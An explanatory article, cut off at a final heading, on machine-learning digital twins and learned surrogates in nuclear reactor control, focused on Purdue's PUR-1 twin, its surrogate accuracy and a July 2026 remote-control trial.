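# Machine-learning digital twins as working parts of nuclear reactor control software

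## Reactor control, protection and simulation

A digital twin of a nuclear reactor is a computer model of one particular plant, kept up to date by live measurements. It sends results back to the plant or its operators. *Digital Twins*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists diagnostics, recommendations and control signals among these results. Detailed physics simulations run far too slowly for this work, so some engineers build the twin around a machine-learning model that reproduces the simulation's answers in a fraction of a second. This model has to work alongside equipment that already controls the reactor and other equipment that can shut it down. The consequences of a wrong answer depend on how fast the reactor can change and how that equipment responds.

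### The chain reaction and its timing

A reactor makes heat by fission, in which a neutron strikes a heavy nucleus, usually uranium-235, and splits it into two lighter ones. Each split releases about 200 million electronvolts, roughly a million times the energy of a typical chemical reaction (Mumpower, 2026, *Nuclear fission*). It also frees two or three neutrons. Some cause further fissions, and the rest leak out of the core or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split.

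The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. At k = 1 the reactor is critical, which is its normal running state, and power stays constant. Reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, measures how far the reactor is from critical. Near criticality it is almost equal to k − 1. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

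Operators adjust reactivity mainly with control rods, which contain a material that absorbs neutrons. Pushing a rod in lowers reactivity and pulling it out raises it. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a working twin of PUR-1, a small pool reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The reactor has three rods. Two are "shim-safety" rods of boron steel, which can drop into the core to stop the reaction. The third, the regulating rod, has a weak effect, and operators use it for fine adjustment.

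Motors move control rods much more slowly than fission proceeds. Most neutrons appear at the instant of fission, and these prompt neutrons produce the next generation within roughly a millionth to a ten-thousandth of a second. Mechanical control is possible only because a small share of neutrons arrives later, from fission fragments that must first decay. Mumpower gives that share as 0.65% for uranium-235. In PUR-1 the delayed fraction, β, is about 0.75%. It is probably higher because delayed neutrons start out slower than prompt ones, so a smaller share of them leaks out of a small core. Theos and colleagues sort PUR-1's delayed neutrons into six groups by decay rate, and weighting each group by its share gives a mean delay of about 11 seconds. Averaged over all neutrons, the time between generations is about 0.08 seconds, hundreds of times longer than for prompt neutrons alone.

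Delayed neutrons greatly slow the rise in power after an increase in reactivity. In an example from *Time-dependent Monte Carlo in fissile systems with beta-delayed neutron precursors* (2021), a single small increase would make power grow about 20,000-fold in one second without delayed neutrons, but only by about a tenth with them.

The standard description of this behaviour is a set of formulas called the point-kinetics equations, which treat the whole core as a single point:

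$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \frac{\rho - \beta}{\Lambda}\,n + \sum_{i=1}^{6} \lambda_i C_i \qquad\qquad \frac{dC_i}{dt} = \frac{\beta_i}{\Lambda}\,n - \lambda_i C_i$$

Here n is the neutron population, which is proportional to power, and Λ is the time between prompt generations. C<sub>i</sub> is the stock of not-yet-decayed fragments in group i, λ<sub>i</sub> is their decay rate, and β<sub>i</sub> is that group's part of β. While ρ is smaller than β, the first term is negative. Prompt neutrons alone would die out, and the reaction continues only because the fragments slowly release more neutrons. Once ρ exceeds β, a threshold called prompt criticality, the term turns positive, and dividing by the tiny Λ makes it very large. In an example from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) training material, with a reactivity of 0.012 and a neutron lifetime of 60 microseconds, power multiplies by seven in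 a hundredth of a second, ignoring delayed neutrons. Operators of TRIGA research reactors cross the threshold on purpose, in short pulses and with fuel designed for it, while other operators stay well below it.

At PUR-1 the margin is a legal requirement. The NRC's *Renewed Facility Operating License* for the reactor caps excess reactivity, the reactivity with every rod at its most reactive position, at 0.006. That is about four-fifths of β, so pulling out all the rods should not bring the core to prompt criticality. The licence also limits any movable experiment in the core to 0.003, on the reasoning that moving it will change power by less than 12% a second. That is slow enough for a person or a computer that acts once a second to control.

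Temperature also changes reactivity, even when the control rods don't move. In most power reactors, hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting, so a rise in power heats the fuel and lowers reactivity. *Dynamic Modeling and Load-Following Control of Small Modular Reactors* (2026) models total reactivity as the sum of contributions from the rods, the fuel temperature and the coolant temperature. Its fuel coefficient is −2.16 × 10⁻⁵ per degree Celsius, so heating the fuel by 100 °C removes about 0.002 of reactivity, nearly a third of the model's delayed neutron fraction. PUR-1 has a maximum power of 12 kilowatts and barely warms its fuel, so results from it may not apply to power reactors, where a twin must predict temperatures correctly to predict power correctly.

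### One turn of the control loop

The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text on a common American design of large pressurised-water plant, describes a control loop that holds the reactor's cooling water at a chosen temperature.

When the grid needs more electricity, the turbine takes more steam, and the pressure at its inlet stage rises. The controller uses that pressure to calculate a reference temperature, which is the temperature the coolant should have at that load. It compares the reference with the highest of the average temperatures measured in the coolant loops. If the coolant is colder than the reference, the controller withdraws the rods, moving them faster when the gap is larger. With less absorber in the core, reactivity becomes slightly positive and power rises over the following seconds. The fuel heats up, then the coolant, and the gap closes. By then,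 temperature feedback has cancelled the reactivity that the rods added, and the reactor is critical again at a higher power.

The rods move slowly. According to an NRC document on another plant's rod drives, the normal speed is 30 inches a minute and the slow setting is 3 inches a minute. In a rod-control system described in another NRC document, operators withdraw the first banks of rods by hand and switch to automatic control only after an indicator light goes out.

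Small reactors use a simpler version. At PUR-1, a servo-controller can move the regulating rod to hold power at a set level, and the plant's digital controller runs on a one-second cycle. Theos and colleagues use a PID controller on test equipment beside the reactor's own controls. It computes its command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Because it responds to errors that have already appeared, it needs no forecast, and so no model of the reactor while it runs.

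### Control, protection and defence in depth

The control system keeps the plant at its target in normal operation. The protection system is separate equipment whose main job is to shut the reactor down if the plant departs from that target. This shutdown is called a trip or scram. In the Westinghouse design, electricity for the rod drives passes through two breakers in series. A trip signal opens both, but opening either one is enough to cut power to the magnetic coils that hold the rods. Every rod then falls into the core by gravity. A power failure has the same result. At PUR-1, the shim-safety rods must reach the bottom within one second of the scram signal.

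Designers sharply separate a reactor's control system from its protection system. The safety report for South Texas Project Unit 3, on file with the NRC, describes the equipment that moves the rods, automatically or on an operator's command, under the heading "Control Systems Not Required for Safety". The case for the plant's safety is supposed to hold even if that equipment malfunctions.

Between normal control and a scram there are usually milder steps. PUR-1's licence sets these, as the latest points at which each must act:

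| Condition at PUR-1 | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Power rising by 6% a second | Interlock: rods cannot move further out |
| Power rising by 8% a second, or at 110% of the operating level | Setback: power comes down without a full shutdown |
| Power rising by 15% a second, or at 120% of the operating level | Scram: the shim-safety rods drop |

If the automatic steps fail, operators can press a scram button at the console or another in the hallway. The reactor also has physical barriers. Aluminium cladding seals the fuel, and at least 13 feet of water covers the core. A fan keeps the reactor room slightly below outside pressure so that air leaks inward, and the ducts have filters. Nuclear engineers call this arrangement defence in depth, meaning several layers that can each limit the harm if the ones before it have failed.

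The layers provide added protection only to the extent that they fail independently. A single fault that disables several layers at once is a common-cause failure. Control and protection are less separate at the sensors than at the breakers. Another chapter of the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* explains that neutron detectors outside the core supply inputs to both systems. Plants install several channels partly for this reason, but a fault common to all of them would affect both control and protection.

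Operators also cannot always directly measure the quantity they must limit. PUR-1's safety limit is a fuel and cladding temperature of 530 °C, chosen because the cladding starts to blister and release radioactive material at about 550 °C. According to Purdue's application to the NRC for its digital control system, no instrument measures this temperature directly. The protection system trips on power instead. Engineers therefore needed a simulation to work out beforehand what power is low enough to keep the fuel and cladding below this limit.

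### Simulation away from the plant

That calculation is an example of safety analysis, one of the two main offline uses of reactor simulation. An analyst picks an accident, chooses inputs that make it worse than expected, runs the calculation and compares the result with the limit. Saad, Mansour and Abd El Wahab (2013), in *Analysis of Reactivity Induced Accident for Control Rods Ejection*, do this for a control rod that shoots out of the core and suddenly adds reactivity. They solve the point-kinetics equations for one uranium-fuelled and one plutonium-fuelled reactor, and compute the resulting pulse of power and temperature as negative temperature feedback sets in.

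PUR-1's licence sets the scram at 12 kilowatts, but the analysts pessimistically assumed that the instruments could be wrong by 50%, so that true power might reach 18 kilowatts, and that the first trip would fail. Under those assumptions, the fuel peaks at 43.2 °C, against a limit of 530 °C. Boiling at the fuel surface would not begin until power reached 98.6 kilowatts. With margins this large, the conclusion holds even if the model is quite wrong, provided the analysts chose the right accidents.

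The plant's owner does the analysis and the regulator's staff review it, over months or years. Purdue applied to renew PUR-1's licence in July 2008 and sent twenty supplementary letters before the NRC issued the renewal in October 2016. In February 2017 Purdue asked to change the reactor's protection and control systems, and the revised licence pages are dated April 2019. The university still had to run acceptance tests and have its own reactor committee review the results before the reactor could restart. These periods covered far more than checking calculations, and much of the time was surely spent waiting. But a reviewer who doubted a number could ask for it again, and nothing in the core depended on a quick answer.

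Operator training is the other main use. A training simulator pairs a copy or likeness of the control room with software that imitates the plant, so that crews can practise start-ups and emergencies. The software has to run in real time, which it can do by using simpler physics than a safety analyst might want. Instructors do the checking. They write the scenario, watch the crew and review its performance afterwards, and they can stop and repeat an exercise that went wrong. A flaw in the software can still teach operators to expect the wrong plant behaviour, but it can do damage only through their actions, and experience on the real plant may correct the error.

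Machine learning is also being introduced to operator training simulators. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026) reports an agreement between the software company Nuclearn and the simulator maker GSE Solutions. Instructors would get tools that draft scenarios from plain-language requests and summarise how a crew performed. The companies also plan decision support for operators that draws on simulator data, which could extend the software's use beyond training.

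### Why the detailed codes cannot run live

The PUR-1 twin is based on two high-fidelity codes, which are physics simulations detailed enough to serve as the reference for faster models. One uses random sampling, known as the Monte Carlo method, to follow large numbers of simulated neutrons through the core, and it becomes more precise only by following more of them. The other computes heat and water flow throughout the pool. It has to resolve both the pool, which is about 5 metres deep, and the fuel plates, which are about 2 millimetres thick, in the same calculation.

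Theos and colleagues report typical run times of 2 hours for the neutron code and 8.6 hours for the heat-and-flow code on high-performance computing clusters. The plant's control cycle lasts one second, so the reactor goes through 7,200 cycles during a typical neutron run, and the operators may move the rods many times. Tuning cut the neutron runs to about 18 minutes with little loss of accuracy, but that is still more than a thousand cycles.

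Solving the point-kinetics equations, by contrast, takes well under a second. The equations give total power but not the distribution of neutrons or heat within the core, which takes hours to compute.

A surrogate can supply most of that detail quickly. Engineers run the high-fidelity code in advance under many different conditions and fit a fast model to the results. If they use machine learning to fit it, the model is called a learned surrogate. For PUR-1, the team ran the neutron code for about 2,500 arrangements of the rods. These runs are done before the reactor starts and would take about a month if the 18-minute runs went one after another. One surrogate then uses the current rod heights to calculate k, and another produces a three-dimensional map of the neutrons, both within the one-second cycle. The surrogate adds a second source of error to the code's own, and for rod positions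 the runs did not cover, its answer comes from the fit rather than from a physics calculation.

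## When a digital twin becomes part of the control software

Engineers call very different kinds of software "digital twins". One may only display the reactor on a screen, while another sends commands to a motor. Both can contain the same learned surrogate with the same errors, but an error on the screen does no harm until a person acts on it.

### Model, shadow and twin

The NRC defines a digital twin as a computer counterpart of a real thing or process, "synchronized at a frequency and fidelity sufficient to maintain state concurrence". State concurrence means that the model's state keeps matching the plant's actual state. How often the twin must update depends on its use. Power at PUR-1 can change noticeably within a second, so a twin that forecasts it has to update every second. In an experiment that Theos and colleagues used as a check, the water near the top of the pool warmed by only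 about 0.2 °C an hour, so a model of its temperature can run a few minutes behind with little loss of accuracy.

The NRC's research team also describes a larger system with four elements: the plant, the twin, the data that flow from the plant to the twin, and the actions and recommendations that flow back. Because of that return flow, the twin does more than monitor the plant. The agency lists control as one of the system's five capabilities, alongside information, communication, integration and analysis, and describes it as combining classical methods with machine learning and forecasts of the plant's state. This description comes from a research project and is neither a regulation nor an approval of any particular twin.

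Theos and colleagues also use a classification that Kritzinger and co-authors proposed for manufacturing in 2018, based on how data move. People update a digital model by hand. A digital shadow receives data from the plant automatically but sends none back, while a digital twin also sends data to the plant.

The two schemes can differ on how to classify software that only gives advice. Suppose the software recommends a rod movement and the operator carries it out by hand. The NRC's description counts the recommendation as part of the return flow, although no signal travels from the computer to the plant. On a strict reading of Kritzinger's classification, the software is still a digital shadow. The NRC's broader sense is more useful for judging risk, because an operator who follows a bad recommendation moves the rod just as far as a bad signal would. From here on, "digital twin" includes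 software that only advises, and "digital shadow" means software whose results go to neither the plant nor the people running it.

Many published "twins" neither follow live data from a plant nor act on one. Researchers at the University of New Mexico (2026) trained neural networks to control what they call a digital twin of VSLLIM, a small sodium-cooled reactor designed to produce 1 to 10 megawatts of heat. VSLLIM exists only as a design, so the software has no plant to follow or control and is a digital model rather than a twin. Engineers can use it to train a controller, but good results show directly only how the controller performs in simulation and are indirect evidence of how it would perform in a reactor.

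### Six degrees of influence on the plant

Even true twins can differ in how much they influence the plant. The table lists six roles, from least influence to most.

| Role of the model | Who or what uses its output | What the role adds |
|---|---|---|
| Offline study | An analyst away from the plant | People can check the result before anyone relies on it |
| Live monitoring | An operator watching a display or alarm | The model depends on live data, and a wrong picture can mislead |
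| Advice | An operator deciding what to do next | An error reaches the plant if the operator accepts it |
| Setting targets | An ordinary controller, which pursues the target | Nobody approves each action, but the controller still limits how the plant moves |
| Moving an actuator | A rod drive, pump or valve | Errors and delays act on the reactor directly, at every cycle |
| Protection | The equipment that shuts the reactor down | After a missed trip, there may be nothing left to stop the accident |

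In the Westinghouse temperature controller, for example, a twin could set the target by supplying the reference temperature, leaving the rest of the loop unchanged. If the twin were wrong, the controller would steer the reactor toward the wrong temperature, but it would still move the rods at their usual speed, and the designers could have the software reject any reference outside a fixed range. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) proposes a supervisory controller for advanced reactors that also takes the condition of the equipment into account. Supervisory controllers usually set targets for simpler controllers. This one uses reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and reward, usually in a simulation.

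Some designs fall between setting targets and moving an actuator directly. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID* (2025), a learned controller adds its own signal to that of an ordinary PID controller. The researchers tested what happens when the learned controller fails. The combined system still performed strongly when the learned signal disappeared, but it did worse when the signal stuck at one value, because the PID controller then had to work against a constant push in the wrong direction. In both cases, the PID controller kept the system stable and eventually brought it back to a steady state, which is a good reason to keep the old controller running alongside the new one. The design is still a proposal, but the researchers hope that existing plants might eventually use it to follow demand more closely.

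According to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), since at least the 1990s researchers have explored learned controllers that move a reactor's actuators by themselves, including neural networks that adjust power to follow demand. The paper criticises researchers for often reporting how closely a controller followed one planned change in power, when a plant owner would want to know how often it succeeds across many different situations. The paper's own tests cover many runs, but all of them are in simulators.

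None of the projects described here gives a twin a protection function. PUR-1 currently trips on measured power, although its safety limit is a fuel temperature that no instrument measures. A twin could estimate that temperature and trip the reactor when the estimate got too high. Unlike the present trip, this one would depend on the accuracy of a surrogate, and an estimate 20 °C too low would delay it.

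### Two university reactors and their twins

POWER Magazine's *Idaho Digital Twin Project Trailblazing for Nuclear* describes a digital twin of Idaho State University's AGN-201, a reactor that produces 5 watts of heat. The university and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, unveiled the twin in 2023. A program forwards readings from the reactor's instruments to DeepLynx, the laboratory's data store on a commercial cloud service. Machine-learning programs check the data there for anything unusual, and an operator's display shows the results. The laboratory calls the twin "near real-time" because security firewalls and limits on web traffic forced the team to send the data in batches.

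In tests, operators at the university ran the reactor in various ways without telling the people watching the twin. In one exercise, they secretly put a polyethylene rod or a piece of cadmium foil into the middle of the core to simulate misuse of the reactor. Polyethylene slows neutrons and cadmium absorbs them, so each disturbs the chain reaction. The detection program learns what normal data look like and flags data that differ, so it needs no past examples of tampering. It caught every simulated intrusion, but POWER Magazine gives no count of false alarms, and the team still planned to adjust the alarm thresholds so that the twin could distinguish smaller disturbances from normal variation.

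The AGN-201's twin monitors the reactor live, but the account describes no commands going to the reactor. It counts as a twin only because its alarms and forecasts reach the people who run the reactor. If it were used only by a distant team watching for misuse, it would be a digital shadow.

The University of Texas has a larger research reactor, a TRIGA. The university's *NETL TRIGA Digital Twin* explains that the reactor suits this work because operators start it up daily, change its power often and sometimes pulse it, so it produces far more varied data than a commercial plant that runs at full power for months. The university has compared its simulations with measurements from detectors outside the core and metal foils irradiated inside the reactor, and reports "promising agreement" without giving figures. It also publishes current operating data online.

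Theos and colleagues describe web-based "digital shadows" of research reactors, including the Texas work, as not synchronised with the physical system and unable to interact with it. By Kritzinger's definition, a shadow that doesn't receive live data is a digital model. The Texas project therefore seems to fall between offline study and live monitoring, depending on how much of the published data its models now take in automatically.

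University of Texas' *Texas Nuclear Digital Twin Program* describes an $18.5 million state initiative with a planned two-part design. The shadow would be a detailed simulation kept calibrated with operating data. It would regularly update the twin, a smaller, faster model that would send guidance and automated controls back to the plant. The programme is also studying how to approach the NRC about licensing control systems that contain twins.

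The university hopes that twins will let operators reduce conservative margins at full power, a benefit that doesn't fit neatly into the table of roles. A reactor's owner keeps power somewhat below the true limit because nobody knows the exact conditions inside the core. If the owner runs closer to the limit because of a twin's estimate, an error in that estimate reduces the actual margin, even if the twin has no control over the rods.

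Few university projects have a link that carries commands from the digital twin back to the plant. Theos and colleagues list six university projects, including the Idaho and Texas ones, and credit none with two-way communication with a physical reactor. They scored the projects against requirements they wrote while building their own twin, so their scores deserve some caution, but the accounts from Idaho and Texas agree with them about two-way communication.

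### Two data paths at PUR-1

PUR-1 is the first US reactor with an NRC licence to run on fully digital instrumentation and control. Its sensors connect directly to a nuclear-grade digital controller, which handles more than 2,000 parameters. The controller sends its data to a storage server called a historian, which passes them to the twin. The reactor's network includes a data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction, so the twin can read the reactor's instruments but cannot send anything back to the controller. The diode would also stop a software fault or an intruder in the twin's computers from reaching the controller.

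The twin's commands go by another path to CERVEROS, a separate set of equipment in the reactor pool. CERVEROS has its own industrial controller, temperature sensors and a motor that moves an auxiliary rod. The rod contains indium foils sealed in plastic and mounted on an aluminium extension. Moving it changes reactivity slightly, because the indium absorbs neutrons and the rod displaces water, which slows neutrons and so helps sustain the reaction. CERVEROS works independently of the reactor's own control system, and the twin has no connection to the regulating rod or the shim-safety rods.

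Even with a one-way data link, the control loop can be closed, because it runs through the core. The twin sends a command, the auxiliary rod moves, and the number of neutrons changes. The reactor's own detectors register the change, the diode lets the reading out, and the twin uses it to calculate its next command. Theos and colleagues describe this in their summary as sending recommendations "back to the reactor". That is true of the reactor core, which responds to the rod, but the reactor's control system receives nothing from the twin, so the software is a shadow with respect to that system.

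To measure how strongly the auxiliary rod affects the reactor, the team moved it in small steps and recorded how quickly the neutron count rose or fell after each one, while an operator adjusted the reactor to cancel the disturbance. Beyond about 30 centimetres of travel, each further step had so little effect that detector noise made it hard to measure. The ultrasonic sensor that tracks the rod's position also gave false readings because of reflections from nearby objects, until the team moved the sensor and smoothed its signal. Such a fault was only a nuisance in the auxiliary rod but would be serious in a main control rod.

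The auxiliary rod's small effect on reactivity is probably the best protection in the arrangement. The rod presumably falls under the licence's reactivity limit for movable experiments. If so, even the worst possible command should change power more slowly than the rate that triggers a scram. This protection doesn't depend on the twin's accuracy.

Theos and colleagues built several controllers for the rod: a PID controller, one based on reinforcement learning, and one that uses model predictive control, which forecasts the effects of possible actions before choosing one. But the main trial in their paper tested the twin as a source of advice for the operator. The twin continuously estimated the reactor's state during a run that twice took power from zero to 10%, then 65%, and back to zero. Its power estimates differed from the measured values by 9.2% on average. Before moving a rod, the operator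 could ask the twin for a forecast. A display panel shows the likely consequences of an action along with recommendations, which the operator can choose to try on the auxiliary rod.

The PUR-1 twin monitors, advises and moves an actuator, but the team added that actuator for the purpose. The Purdue group has wanted more automation for some time. Chatzidakis (2025), who leads the group, listed a twin with "various levels of automation" and a remote workstation among the project's objectives. Chatzidakis (2026) still described the goal as experimental validation of semi-autonomous control, at PUR-1 and on the VSLLIM design.

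### The remote-control demonstration of July 2026

Part of the interest in remote control is commercial. Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* explains that many planned small reactors would share a control centre some distance away. The centre could serve reactors in remote or rural areas if it could communicate with them digitally.

Idaho National Laboratory's news release *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (13 July 2026) announced a trial at PUR-1 with Purdue and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The trial used a real-time link between the laboratory's high-performance computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. The system calculated how to move the auxiliary rod and sent the instructions through DeepLynx, which also stored data for the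 AGN-201 twin.

The researchers began with what the laboratory calls a digital control loop, which adjusted the rod automatically to reduce small fluctuations in power. They then used a reinforcement-learning model to make the loop more autonomous. Nobody moved a control rod by hand during the live adjustments. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout, and Chris Ritter, who directs the laboratory's scientific computing and AI division, said they could override the loop.

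The trial showed that software hundreds of miles away can adjust the power of a real reactor through a cloud connection. Each reading and command had to cross several networks, and a correction that arrives late can make a fluctuation worse. Delayed neutrons help a great deal because they give a remote controller seconds to respond to a small disturbance.

The machine learning's contribution is much harder to determine. The laboratory describes the reinforcement-learning model as "running in software that simulates how physical forces interact within the reactor", but Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the learned model itself as simulating those forces. The most natural reading is that a learned controller used a physics simulation to choose the rod's movements, but neither account confirms this or gives the power level,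 the length of the run, the size of the fluctuations or the communication delay. Without a comparison between the learned controller and the simpler loop, nobody outside the project can tell whether learning improved anything.

Another gap concerns PUR-1's own servo-controller, which can also hold power steady. The laboratory reports no manual rod movements but does not say whether the servo-controller was running. If it was, it accounted for some of the steadiness.

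A technical paper could answer these questions, but the three institutions do not appear to have published one by early October 2026. No later trial on a working reactor seems to have taken place. In September, Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, called the demonstration the first of its kind in the United States, a narrower claim than the laboratory's "for the first time". More trials may follow. In March, Idaho National Laboratory (2026) listed hardware demonstrations in progress for ACORN, a predictive controller it is developing for very small reactors, and named PUR-1 and the Neutron Radiography Reactor. Until then, it had shown ACORN working only in simulation.

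The July trial is weak evidence of how a learned controller would behave in a power reactor. A large power reactor produces roughly a quarter of a million times as much heat as PUR-1, and its controller has to handle strong temperature feedback, which PUR-1 hardly has. The fuel in a power reactor also keeps producing substantial heat after a scram and needs cooling for days, so shutting down doesn't end the danger as it practically does at PUR-1. The task in the trial was also limited to trimming small fluctuations with a weak rod. The researchers did not report a start-up, a large change in power, a failed sensor or a lost connection, the situations in which a plant owner would most want to know how a learned controller behaves.

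### What "safety-critical" means for a control component

Ritter's assurance raises a question about words. If the reactor's safety systems always have the final say, is the twin safety-critical at all?

There is a good argument that the twin isn't safety-critical. A plant's safety case is supposed to hold even if the control equipment malfunctions, as with the rod controls in the South Texas safety report. The same applies to a twin that takes over part of the controller's job. On this view, calling the twin safety-critical would confuse control equipment with protection equipment, which designers have worked hard to keep separate, and might encourage people to rely on the twin for safety when they should rely on the protection system.

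The opposing case starts with how often the protection system has to act. If a poor controller pushes the plant to its trip limits ten times as often, the protection system has ten times as many chances to fail. Control and protection may also share neutron detectors, so a single bad reading can mislead the twin and weaken the protection at the same time. The owner may also come to depend on the twin without giving it a formal safety role, as the Texas hope of smaller margins suggests. People who take this view can fairly say that relying on the protection system to catch control errors is a complete answer only if that system is perfect.

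The first argument is right about which equipment the safety case relies on, and the second is right about which equipment can affect safety. Almost anything in the control room can affect safety, so a term covering all of it would be of little use. From here on, a function is "safety-critical" only if the plant's safety case relies on it. Regulators' formal safety classes are more detailed and don't always match this definition.

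One way to test whether a twin is safety-critical is to check whether the safety case would still hold if the twin sent the worst output it physically can at the worst moment. At PUR-1 it should still hold, because the auxiliary rod is weak and the scram is separate, so the twin there is a control component but not a safety-critical one. It would become safety-critical if it triggered the scram itself, or if the owner used its estimates to justify running the reactor closer to a limit.

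## How a learned surrogate is built and kept in step with the plant

Before the reactor starts, engineers decide what a learned surrogate should predict, fit it to runs of the high-fidelity code and test it. Once the reactor is running, software feeds live measurements to the surrogate, corrects its estimates and passes them to an operator or a controller. Each step can add errors that later steps do not always remove.

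### Inputs, outputs and training runs

A live surrogate can use only inputs that the plant supplies while it runs. At PUR-1 these are mainly the rod positions. The surrogate for k returns a single number. The surrogate that Theos and colleagues built for the neutron map takes four numbers, the heights of the three control rods and the auxiliary rod. It returns the neutron flux, which measures how many neutrons pass through each part of the core every second. The map divides the core into a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, so the output is a million numbers.

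For the training runs, the team varied the rod heights in steps of 0.1 centimetres. About 2,500 runs are far too few to cover every combination at that spacing. A full grid of that size over four rods could include only about seven heights per rod, since 7⁴ is 2,401. The runs must therefore leave wide gaps between some combinations, and the surrogate has to interpolate across them.

Plant records can replace simulation runs, but there are seldom enough of them. Daniell, Kobayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-Informed Multi-Stage Deep Learning Framework Development*, wanted to predict the steady power that a 200-kilowatt research reactor at Missouri University of Science and Technology reaches after a rod movement. Twenty-one months of the reactor's logs gave them 542 usable power changes, after they left out shutdowns and any change that took more than an hour. They judged this too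 few to train on, so they randomly altered the recorded rod heights and calculated the resulting power with a simple physics formula.

These altered records made up most of the training data, and the original records served as the test. The model put the final power in the correct one of five bands 96% of the time. But it had trained on altered copies of the test cases, which made the test easier, and the score is weak evidence of how well the model would predict power in conditions missing from the logs.

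The Missouri logs also show why a surrogate has to match a particular plant at a particular time. The operators used four core arrangements over the 21 months. The regulating rod's total effect on reactivity was about a fifth weaker in one arrangement than in another, so a surrogate fitted to one would mispredict the effect of the same rod movement in the other.

### Three ways to fit the model

For k, the PUR-1 team used Gaussian-process regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with every training run. It gives both an estimate and a variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is:

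$$\hat{k}(x) = \boldsymbol{\kappa}^{T} M^{-1}\mathbf{y} \qquad\qquad s^2(x) = \kappa(x,x) - \boldsymbol{\kappa}^{T} M^{-1}\boldsymbol{\kappa}$$

Here x is the new set of rod heights and **y** lists the values of k that the code calculated in the training runs. The function κ, called the kernel, measures how similar two sets of rod heights are. The vector **κ** holds the similarities between x and each training run, and the matrix M holds the similarities between each pair of training runs.

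PUR-1's default kernel is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two sets of heights and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as d grows. If σ were 5 centimetres, a run 5 centimetres away would have a similarity of 0.61 and one 15 centimetres away only 0.01, so nearby runs would largely determine the answer.

The method's main attraction is its variance, which is small close to the training runs and grows in the gaps between them, so the twin can warn an operator when an estimate rests on little data. The variance covers only the uncertainty about what the code would have calculated. If the code is wrong, the estimate can be wrong even where the variance is tiny. Doubling the number of runs also makes the fitting take about eight times as much computation, and the method suits a single output much better than a million.

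For the flux map, the team used a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable coefficients called weights. The first layers expand the four rod heights into a coarse grid of 25 × 25 × 25 cells with eight values in each. Later layers double the resolution twice and combine the values into one flux per cell. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the network's map and the code's map. The team trained on the logarithm of the flux because the few cells with very high flux would otherwise have dominated the fit.

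A network like this produces the whole map at once, and its running time does not depend on how many runs it was trained on. Unlike a Gaussian process, it does not provide a variance with its predictions, so engineers have to add one, for instance by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ.

Neural operators are a more flexible kind of network. An ordinary network turns a fixed list of numbers into another fixed list, while a neural operator learns how one whole function depends on another. Its input could be the reactor's power over the past hour, and its output the temperature at any point in the fuel. In one common design, the temperature at position r is a sum of learned shapes:

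$$T(r) \approx \sum_{j} b_j(u)\, t_j(r)$$

One network takes the power history u and calculates the amounts b<sub>j</sub>. Another calculates the shapes t<sub>j</sub> at any requested position, so engineers can change the grid without retraining. However, the training runs have to cover a wide variety of power histories, which is much harder than covering a range of rod heights.

*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* cites earlier work in which neural operators ran 1,000 times faster than conventional methods with similar accuracy. That might still be too slow for PUR-1, where the 18-minute neutron run would take 1.1 seconds, slightly longer than the control cycle, and the 8.6-hour heat-and-flow run would take about 31 seconds. The flux surrogate also has little need for the extra flexibility of neural operators, because four numbers describe its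 input.

### Testing on held-out runs

Engineers test a surrogate on runs kept out of its training. The PUR-1 team split its 2,500 flux runs into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The network's flux differed from the code's by 3.62% on average, but by up to 70% in some cells near the control rods, the neutron source and the edges of the grid. Flux is low in those places, so a small absolute error becomes a large percentage error. Even so, the average is a poor guide to the flux map's accuracy around a rod.

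For the k surrogate, Theos and colleagues report two common scores. The root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical size of the errors, is 0.0097. The other score, R², compares those errors with the natural spread of the data, and at 0.9988 it is close to the perfect value of 1. Both look excellent, but together they reveal a problem. R² equals 1 − RMSE²/s², where s is now the standard deviation of the test outputs, so a reader can work out the spread:

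$$s = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{1-R^2}} = \frac{0.009723}{\sqrt{0.0012}} \approx 0.28$$

Values of k at PUR-1 cannot plausibly vary that much. The licence keeps k from rising more than about 0.006 above 1, so a spread of 0.28 would require many values far below 1, some of them near zero. The most likely explanation is that the team rescaled k to run from 0 to 1 before fitting and reported the error on that scale, since numbers spread evenly over that range have a standard deviation of 0.29. This is an inference, as the paper does not mention rescaling k. The scores for another kernel the team tried imply a spread of 0.20, which does not fit with the rest, so one of the published figures may also be wrong.

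The scale on which the error is measured matters for safety. If 0.0097 were an error in k itself, it would exceed PUR-1's delayed neutron fraction of 0.0075, and the surrogate could predict that a steady reactor was prompt-critical. If it is instead a fraction of the range of k, and we assume that range is 0.08, the typical error would be 0.0097 × 0.08, or about 0.0008, roughly a tenth of the delayed fraction. In the point-kinetics equations with PUR-1's delayed neutron data, an extra 0.0008 of reactivity still doubles the power in under a minute. A model that relied on this surrogate alone could therefore predict a steady climb while the real reactor's power stayed flat.

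Percentage errors can mislead in a similar way. The PUR-1 heat-and-flow code matched measured water temperatures near the top of the pool to within 1.37% on average, which is nearly 0.4 °C at about 27 °C. The water warmed by only 1 °C during the five-hour experiment, so the average error was more than a third of the change the code was supposed to predict.

### How errors build up between the code and the core

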